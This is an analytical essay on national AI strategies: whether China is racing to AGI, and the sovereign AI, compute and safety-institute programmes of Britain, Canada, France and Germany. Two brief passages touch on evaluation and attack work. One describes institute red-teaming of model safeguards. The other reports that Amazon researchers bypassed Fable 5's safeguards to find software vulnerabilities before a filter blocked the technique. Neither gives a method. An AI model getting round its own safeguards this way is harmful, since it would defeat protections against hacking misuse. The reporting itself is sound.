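Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejects the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, presents technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race.

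Rendall and colleagues rely on both papers. They think that some Americans who tell the story believe it and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from competition inflated a foreign danger. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs indicated that it had only a handful.

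AI companies do have an interest in describing AI as a race. Edemilson Paraná (2026) makes a similar point in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He observes that OpenAI has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win" while arguing about infrastructure and policy. He also accepts that there is a real rivalry behind such language, which is a more careful position than calling the race a fiction and a notable one for a state magazine to print.

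A story can still be true when the people telling it benefit from it. The air force would have had the same interest in Soviet missiles if there had been hundreds of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about origins is a reason to discount what American executives say about China, but showing what Chinese leaders want requires evidence from China.

Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They say China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". Drawing on Ó hÉigeartaigh, they also suggest that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If Chinese officials think this way, the half-sentence in the five-year plan is about what one would expect.

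China's published AI plans for hospitals and factories don't rule out a secret AGI project known to only a few people, since a government with such a project would publish the same plans. The plans are still some evidence of China's actual policy, because officials throughout the country act on them and a state of that size would find it hard to pursue one technology policy in writing and another in practice.

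### The argument that China is racing

The founders' statements matter more in China than they would elsewhere, because the Communist Party has ways of directing private companies that an American president lacks. If DeepSeek or Alibaba came close to AGI, the state could take over the effort quickly. On this view, it hardly matters that the government has no AGI programme of its own, since it can let companies take the risks and step in when one succeeds. But on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, whether China is racing depends on what drives Beijing's decisions now, not on what it could do later.

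Some analysts also think Western readers look for AGI in the wrong place. William Hannas and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that Wuhan's citywide deployment of AI gives China an alternative route to AGI. Systems that learn from the physical world might become generally capable in ways that models trained mainly on text do not. The wording of the five-year plan is consistent with this, since the clause about AGI directly follows the passage about robots, agents and swarms. Chinese scholars also describe the US and Chinese routes as different. Lu Chuanying's essay in CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from a research centre at Tsinghua University, compares the two countries' paths to AGI.

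If Hannas is right, spreading AI through the economy is a way of racing to AGI, so the two can't be contrasted. But this makes the charge of racing too easy to prove, because almost every country wants AI in its factories. Productivity is a sufficient reason to want robots, so showing that China is racing would require some sign that its planners chose factory robots because they expected them to lead to AGI.

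The drive for home-made chips is the most expensive part of Chinese policy, and it is consistent with either view of whether China is racing. A state would want its own chips if it expected a contest over AGI, but also if it had just lost access to foreign ones. Trivium China notes that the five-year plan has a full section on technological self-reliance and calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views, points out that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted chip exports, and that China's high-technology ambitions go back decades. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe an industry that is working around its shortage of computing power through hardware, open models and data.

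China's policy on foreign chips is more revealing, and it fits badly with a sprint to AGI. In 2025 its regulators pressed companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, a chip that Washington had cleared for sale to China and that many Chinese developers wanted. A government that thought AGI was two or three years away, and that coming second meant subjection, would surely have let them buy it. Beijing apparently preferred to protect its own chipmakers, even if that slowed its AI companies. It may also have been bargaining, or worried that the chips were insecure, so this evidence is not decisive.

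In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models such as Claude and GPT. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use the method, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Even if the American agencies are right, companies that want to catch up cheaply would probably use distillation whether they were seeking AGI or customers.

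Rendall and colleagues themselves cite contrary evidence, an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Wu's speech the month before is a clear example. Such talk may become more common as models improve, and a judgement about Chinese intentions that was right in 2025 could be out of date by 2027.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

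In September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on a slowdown, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry to comment on the calls for one, which Elon Musk had joined, and on Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Guo replied that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance.

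Guo rejected the alarm about China, but he did not say whether AI development should slow down, or whether China would slow down if others did. His remarks therefore fell short of the flat refusal that some people heard in them.

Amodei's proposal was hard for China to accept because agreeing would have meant staying behind. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. KPBS reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. That weekend, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

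The ministry had taken much the same line in June, when its spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and should not slide into confrontation, according to China Daily. On the day of Guo's answer, the ministry also publicised Xi's offer to start an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large developing economies. Chinese officials evidently fear American dominance of AI and want the technology to spread widely. They have said much less about the danger that people could lose control of it in a race.

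### What would settle the question

Large budgets, chip factories and speeches about cooperation are consistent with China either racing to AGI or not. The most useful evidence is how it allocates its scarce computing power. With perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, China cannot run an all-out AGI project and also supply every hospital, factory and chatbot in the country. If the state began to concentrate the best chips in one or two laboratories and left commercial services short, that would be strong evidence of racing. If chips continue to go to dozens of competing companies and local data centres, it is more likely that China is not racing. An all-out project would be hard to hide completely because customers would notice the shortage.

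A halt in publishing would be another sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Chinese developers still publish a great deal, including the weights of many of their best models, and DeepSeek described its method for training R1 in the journal *Nature*. Openness is partly a commercial tactic for companies that are behind and want users, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. But if all the leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing within a few months of one another, it would be reasonable to suspect a government order.

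Neither sign had clearly appeared by the autumn of 2026. On the public evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state is trying to lead the AI industry and end its reliance on American suppliers. This competition is intense but does not meet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a race to AGI. That conclusion is less certain for the next few years than for the past.

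An American government in a trust dilemma needs to answer the harder question of what China would do once superintelligence looked close. Nothing Beijing has published settles this. Chinese leaders may not have decided, and American behaviour could influence their choice. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. Paraná describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs tighter restrictions and faster development, and each government sees the other's response as proof that it was right. By acting on the assumption that China is racing, the United States could make that assumption true.

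## What the United Kingdom and Canada are trying to do

British and Canadian researchers made several of the discoveries behind modern AI, but neither country has a large company of its own at the frontier. Both governments now want sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or chips that a state can use without another state's permission. They also want more businesses and public services to use AI. Neither government lists AGI among the goals of its main AI strategy.

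| Programme | Public money | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| UK public supercomputers | Up to £2 billion | Research and growth |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Growth and independence |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (2025) | Security |
| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion | Independence |
| Canada's "AI for All" strategy | Over C$2 billion | Adoption |
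| Canadian stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Independence |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, and a further promise of C$50 million | Safety |

A Canadian dollar is worth about 70 American cents. Some rows overlap, so the sums don't add up to a total.

### How the research ended up in American companies

In the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Groups in Toronto and Montreal kept working on them. Geoffrey Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, and from 2004 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funded a small programme he led. Yoshua Bengio built a similar group at the University of Montreal. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image recognition contest.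 Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Nearly all frontier models today are neural networks.

The three men then formed a company with no products and auctioned it. Google won with a bid of $44 million. The losing bidders reportedly included Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Bengio stayed in Montreal, but in 2020 the American software firm ServiceNow bought Element AI, a company he had co-founded there.

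Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit aim of building AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders later spent years asking for more legal independence, and Google turned them down in 2021. Britain keeps the jobs and expertise, but Google, based in California, decides what the laboratory builds and who may use it.

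If Google had not bought DeepMind, the company would have needed another investor willing to bear heavy losses for a decade, and it is hard to think of a British one. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, more than Google had reportedly paid for it, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Canada had a similar problem. Its universities could afford to invent the methods, which they published, but the companies with the most computing power gained the most from them. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), ministers complain that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere".

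### British plans for growth and computing power

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for UK ministers, who accepted all 50 of its recommendations. He argued that AI "could be the government’s single biggest lever" for achieving its main goals, above all economic growth. The plan covers computing power and data, wider use of AI, and support for British companies. In January 2026 the government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions, though some of the actions only required it to publish a further plan.

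The best-known promise was to expand Britain's "sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030", which the UK government called "critical if the UK is to keep pace" in its response to Clifford. According to the government's *Expanding the AI Research Resource*, the target applies only to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* set aside up to £2 billion for public computing, including over £1 billion for this expansion and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In 2024, ministers had shelved an earlier plan for a machine there.

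The largest machine in the AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Twenty times as many would be about 110,000, or 0.6% of Stanford HAI's figure for the global total at the end of 2025. The world will probably have far more by 2030. The expansion would be very useful to British scientists, but it would not let Britain keep pace with the United States or China.

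The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the Sovereign AI Unit, a public venture capital fund, in April 2026. It invests between £1 million and £10 million in each company, according to *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The fund also offers start-ups faster visas for their staff, help with procurement and time on public supercomputers. In effect, it is meant to prevent another sale like DeepMind's. According to Public Sector Executive's *Sovereign AI unit launched to back startups that transform daily life*, the aim is to help companies grow while keeping expertise, decisions and economic value in the country.

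The fund is small for that purpose. UKTN's *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI unit* (2026) reports that British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025, twelve times the fund's budget. A company that outgrows a £10 million investment will have to look for money elsewhere, often in America. The computing time is also limited. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the maximum as 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), which would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for about a week. DeepSeek used nearly 2.8 million GPU hours on the final training run for the model on which R1 is built, so a British start-up could use its allowance to train a good specialised model, but not one close to the frontier.

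The UK government can also help AI companies by buying from them. In *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, it offers to buy technology that works as a prototype but has not yet found a market. One part of the competition covers national security, and another, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, covers ways to test and secure AI agents. An early contract may help a young company more than a grant, because it shows other customers that the product works.

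### American money in British data centres

Most new computing power in Britain will come from private companies, many of them American. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the British and American governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which promised cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. At the same time, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale also announced Stargate UK, a plan for data centres in Britain.

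The agreement was not legally binding, and Washington suspended it within three months. American officials were unhappy with Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards, neither of which has much to do with AI. The companies' investments were separate commitments, so the suspension did not cancel them, but the companies can still delay or abandon them.

These investments bring jobs and let British customers run AI on British soil, but they do much less to reduce Britain's dependence on the United States. An American company that owns a data centre in Britain must still obey American law, and the American government can restrict the chips it uses. The dispute over the agreement is a mild example of why this dependence matters, since Washington was willing to use cooperation on technology to get trade concessions.

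### The AI Security Institute

Britain has more influence through testing AI than through building it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Unusually for a government body, the institute hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 it had a budget of £66 million a year.

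Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of "AI safety". The institute's work changed less, because it had always put much of its effort into dangerous capabilities, and it continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

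The institute's influence depends on companies giving it access to models before release. Its staff test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around the model's safeguards. The company can then fix problems before the public can use the model. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in this way.

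Early access lets British ministers and intelligence agencies learn what a new model can do before most other governments, and warn banks or hospitals about a new kind of attack. A British finding may also change a model that people use worldwide, an influence that a country without a frontier company would otherwise have little chance of having. The institute also spreads its methods by publishing Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use.

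Companies have reasons to cooperate with the government, which has experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some of what these experts know is secret, and no company could easily hire them all. A company also benefits if it can tell customers that a respected public body has tested its product.

But access is voluntary. Companies choose which models to share and for how long, and the institute cannot stop a release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not given it models before release, despite their promises the previous year. Access improved later, but a company in a hurry could cut the testing short, and the institute may hesitate to criticise companies whose goodwill it depends on. The institute has real influence, but it could lose that influence quickly if American companies or the American government decided the institute was a nuisance.

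### From research to adoption in Canada

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. It committed C$125 million, most of it for research and talent, and supported institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?* describes the strategy as mainly an effort to recruit leading researchers. It recruited them well, but Canadian businesses have been slow to use the technology that Canadian researchers helped to invent. In the year to mid-2025, only 12% used AI to produce goods or services.

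In December 2024, Justin Trudeau's government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which provided up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. The government offered up to C$240 million of this to Cohere, Canada's leading developer of AI models, which needed more computing power.

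Evan Solomon, a former journalist, became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025 under the new prime minister, Mark Carney. He first suggested that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*), and he promised a new strategy by the end of the year. The strategy, "AI for All", came out on 4 June 2026, and by then he was talking about finding a balance.

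Canada's first aim is adoption. Its government says that "adoption will drive AI’s benefits for Canadians" and wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. It treats safety mainly as a means to this end, because it reasons that people will not use what they do not trust. Canada came 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Better privacy laws and a certificate for trustworthy products may reassure people who worry about their personal data, but they are unlikely to reassure those who fear for humanity.

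The second aim is independence. Ministers want computing infrastructure that cannot be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". They do not name a government, but Canada had spent the previous year in a trade dispute with Washington, and most of its cloud computing comes from American companies. Under the strategy's "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada would build what it can at home, and work with allies or buy existing products for the rest.

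The Canadian government cites an estimate that the country's businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, measured by the electricity it uses. The Canadian-controlled projects the government hopes to support would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15% of the need, and could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Ministers expect the large cloud companies to supply much of the remainder, and say foreign investment is still welcome.

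Reports of the cost can be confusing because there are two different sums of about C$2 billion. The first is the compute money from 2024, which the new strategy continues. The second pays for programmes such as training and business adoption. The Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy* presents the second sum as new investment, but Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* notes that the measures include some the government had already announced. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

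The strategy also promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tracks risks, does technical research and evaluates models. The institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. At C$10 million a year, it was far smaller than its British counterpart, and it has had much less access to unreleased models. Its strength is research, as Canada has many of the field's best scientists, including Bengio, who now works mainly on making AI safe. It also cooperates with the British institute and helps to pay for the Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

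### Canada's bet on Cohere

Cohere is the Canadian company closest to being a frontier developer. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while he was an intern at Google. He co-founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. The company sells models that banks, companies and governments can run on their own computers, so they can keep sensitive data in-house. Gomez has usually presented Cohere as a practical business and has shown little enthusiasm for the pursuit of AGI.

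On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. This is probably the largest equity commitment a Canadian government has ever made to a technology company, according to *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* in BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication. Canada's approach is very different from Britain's, since it may put more into one company than Britain's whole Sovereign AI fund contains, and over 80 times as much as the fund's largest stake. If Cohere fails, Canada will have gained little from the investment.

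The government will pay in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, both by 2030. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Carney said the purpose was "to build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms".

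Solomon said the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table". The government has not disclosed the size of its stake, but C$1.6 billion would buy roughly 4% of the company at the C$35.7 billion valuation given by Cohere (2026). A 4% shareholder cannot normally block a sale or choose a chief executive. The government's influence comes mainly from the conditions and from its ability to withhold later payments, and it will weaken once those payments are made.

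The investment is part of a funding round with a target of up to C$7 billion, but Digital Magazin's *Cohere* points out that the company has confirmed only a first closing and has not said how much money it has received. Even the full amount, about US$4.9 billion, is what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend every two and a half days in 2026. Cohere says it will use the money to train "frontier‑level enterprise models". It may well build excellent tools for banks on that budget, but it seems unlikely to win a race to AGI if computing power decides the outcome.

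Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German company that once tried to build frontier models and now mostly helps governments and businesses to use AI. They disclosed the plan in April 2026, with the support of both governments, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* (Marchandon) reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere is much larger, with annual recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025, whereas Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show less than €1 million. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) cites a source who describes Cohere as the buyer. The merger still needed regulatory approval in September, and Rieger (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, described it as "in the final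 stages" at the end of October, although some reports treat it as complete.

The company Canada has chosen to make it more independent will therefore rely a good deal on foreigners. The German retail group Schwarz, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is the lead investor and will supply computing capacity. Nvidia is also an investor. This arrangement can still make Canada more independent, because a country that depends on several partners is harder to threaten than one that depends on a single neighbour. However, the company will still need American chips.

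Sean Mullin of the Munk School in Toronto makes a more modest case for the investment in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. He does not expect Cohere to replace the American giants, but he thinks Canada and Europe need an alternative in case foreign governments use AI as leverage. For that purpose, Cohere's models need to be good enough that a hospital or a ministry could switch to them if an American supplier cut it off, even if they are far from the best. How good that is depends on the task and on how fast the best models improve. A model two years behind may be adequate for writing letters but useless for defending a network against the latest hacking tools.

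## What France and Germany are trying to do

Like Britain and Canada, France and Germany want sovereign AI, which European politicians treat as part of technological sovereignty. Thorsten Holz, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, says technological sovereignty does not require a country to make everything itself, as long as it can still use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. France is pursuing sovereign AI with data centres, nuclear electricity and Mistral AI, the European Union's best-known developer of general-purpose models. Germany puts more of its effort into AI for factories and engineering firms. Neither government has a programme to build AGI.

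Europe's dependence on foreign technology goes well beyond AI. The EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. European companies mostly chose those providers because their products were better, and Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS thinks most companies still put productivity ahead of sovereignty. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales agreed to work with Google Cloud on a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, so a project meant to reduce this dependence may itself run on American technology.

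### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company needed permission before letting any foreign national use them, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it.

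The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

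The US government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the weaker models that had passed its tests, so outsiders could check the claim. It then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

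This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It came a week after the European Commission presented its plans for technological sovereignty. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, warned that other countries could disconnect a dependent nation overnight. The Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". At the G7 summit in Évian that week, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let allies bypass the American block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

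The order probably did little practical harm, because the models had come out only three days earlier and few businesses could have come to depend on them. A ban on every American model would be much worse, and it might last longer if it affected only foreigners. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. A company that could verify nationality could cut off Europeans and keep serving Americans.

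The order applied to people because of their nationality, wherever they were, so running Fable 5 in one of Europe's planned data centres would not have helped a French user. A European model would have kept working, and so would an open-weight model the user had already downloaded.

### French data centres and nuclear power

On 9 February 2025, the day before an AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it for data centres. Companies and foreign investment funds were to provide the money over several years. The largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates (€30 billion to €50 billion) and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield (€20 billion). The French state spends far less on its national AI strategy, which cost €2.4 billion according to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.

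France's main attraction for AI data centres is its electricity. Nuclear reactors supply about two-thirds of its power with very low carbon emissions, and in 2024 the country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours, an average of about 10 gigawatts. A large AI data centre may use one gigawatt. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) expects data centres in Europe to cluster where energy is cheap and plentiful, as in France and Scandinavia, or where industry, finance or tax rules attract them, as in Germany, Britain and Ireland.

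By January 2026 officials had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the French digital ministry's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts, nearly half the capacity of France's nuclear reactors. Only projects totalling 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth of that, had both a site and a commitment to connect them to the grid. France's usual power surplus could supply those projects for most of the year, but not all 28.6 gigawatts.

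The ministry gave no figure for money spent or data centres finished. LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* says work had begun at all 26 sites, but the ministry claimed only that developers had secured them. The five sites with the fastest access to large amounts of power still needed three to four years to be connected. Most of the promised capacity therefore cannot be running before about 2029, and the €109 billion should not be counted as computing power that France already has.

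Some of the promised projects have also lost their original backers. The British company Fluidstack had planned to open a €10 billion, one-gigawatt data centre at Le Bosquel, near Amiens, in 2026. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had abandoned the project. FrenchWeb's *FLUIDSTACK* adds that the company was leaving its other French projects, including one linked to Mistral, as it expanded in the United States. American AI companies could offer it large contracts immediately.

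Macron found a replacement in SoftBank, which also backs Stargate. In June 2026 it promised €45 billion for three data centres in northern France, one of them at Le Bosquel, with a combined 3.1 gigawatts by 2031. That was about half of the €93 billion that companies pledged at that year's Choose France investment summit, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. SoftBank and the government had put the deal together in barely two months, and the feasibility studies had not started. Data4, a data-centre company that Brookfield owns, was much further along with a 700-megawatt campus at Escaudain, but Mediacités' *Data centers* (2026) reports that it was only just signing a preliminary contract for the land and had not yet applied for building permits.

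The sums are hard to add up, partly because the government announces some projects more than once. Alliancy's *La France s'impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d'IA* (2026) notes that several of the June pledges repeated or updated earlier ones. One was for a campus at Fouju, near Paris, backed by the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. The first phase is expected to cost between €7.5 billion and €8.5 billion, and the campus could eventually use 1.4 gigawatts.

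Some totals also leave out the chips. The American company Equinix expects the buildings for a campus of 250 to 380 megawatts in Bordeaux to cost €3 billion, and filling them with AI servers could cost another €12 billion. Together, that is at least €39 billion per gigawatt. SoftBank's plan comes to less than €15 billion per gigawatt, so its customers would probably have to pay for most of the chips.

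Macron said in June that Europe was "clearly in the process of closing the gap" in computing capacity (Brussels Signal, 2026). France may well become Europe's leading host for data centres, but most of the owners would be foreign, and they could rent the capacity to American AI companies as easily as to French ones.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta. The company became known for small open-weight models that performed unusually well for their size. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking equipment, contributed €1.3 billion to the round and received about 11% of Mistral. Other shareholders include Bpifrance, Nvidia and several American venture capital funds.

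Mistral is therefore a European company with a lot of American investment. That matters less than it did for DeepMind, because a minority shareholder cannot decide who may use Mistral's models. A takeover could change this, and Mistral keeps needing money. In June 2026 it was in talks to raise €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Politico. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 40 times as much.

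In December 2025 Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company said it had trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which is few by American standards. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, said in June 2026 that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. Mistral released Large 4 in October, after his assessment, but a new model does not remove the difference in money and computing power he described.

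Like Cohere, Mistral can appeal to customers who do not need the newest American model. The French armed forces, which have a particularly good reason to avoid a foreign supplier, have an agreement to use its models. Mensch told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the rhetoric around AGI was "about creating God", and that he believed in neither God nor AGI.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a more ambitious plan in Paris. His company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world works. LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the American lead in language models will matter less than it seems, and Europe could catch up by finding a better method. Basing a national policy on this would be risky, since most leading companies are still betting on language models.

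### Germany's preference for industry

In July 2025 the German cabinet adopted its High-Tech Agenda, which covers six fields, including AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. The government wants AI to generate 10% of Germany's economic output by 2030. Germany could reach that target using only foreign models, but the government also wants more domestic computing power and at least one of the large European AI data centres.

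Germany has a good reason to concentrate on industry. Manufacturing makes up about a fifth of its economy, and companies such as Siemens and Bosch have decades of data on how machines run and fail. American AI companies cannot collect such data from the internet. A German firm can use it to predict when a turbine will break down, and can sell those predictions even if it did not build the underlying model.

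This strategy may work less well if general models keep improving. A system that could do the work of a good engineer would need much less specialised training, and its developer could sell it to manufacturers worldwide. German companies would still have their data and machines, but they might have to share more of their profits with whoever supplied the AI. By leaving AGI to others, Germany is in effect betting that AGI will arrive late or that several suppliers will compete to sell it.

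Aleph Alpha, Cohere's merger partner, started in Heidelberg in 2019 and was Germany's best-known attempt to build large language models. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding from German companies including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz, but only about €110 million was equity investment. Much of the rest was research funding and promised orders. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a European language model was not enough for a business. The company turned to software that helps customers run AI models, including those of other companies.

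Germany has some large computers. JUPITER, in the western town of Jülich, was Europe's fastest supercomputer when it opened in September 2025. It cost about €500 million, half of it from European funds, and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, eight times as many as Mistral used to train Large 3. A German laboratory could train a serious language model on it. But a company trying to keep up with OpenAI would need it for months at a time, and climate scientists, physicists and many others use it too.

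Deutsche Telekom opened the Industrial AI Cloud, a commercial project in Munich, with Nvidia in February 2026. It cost about €1 billion and has nearly 10,000 chips for companies to rent. Manufacturers can use it to simulate factories or train robots while keeping their data in Germany. SAP and OpenAI plan to offer American models to German public bodies from data centres in Germany. This would give similar control over data, but no protection from an order like the one in June.

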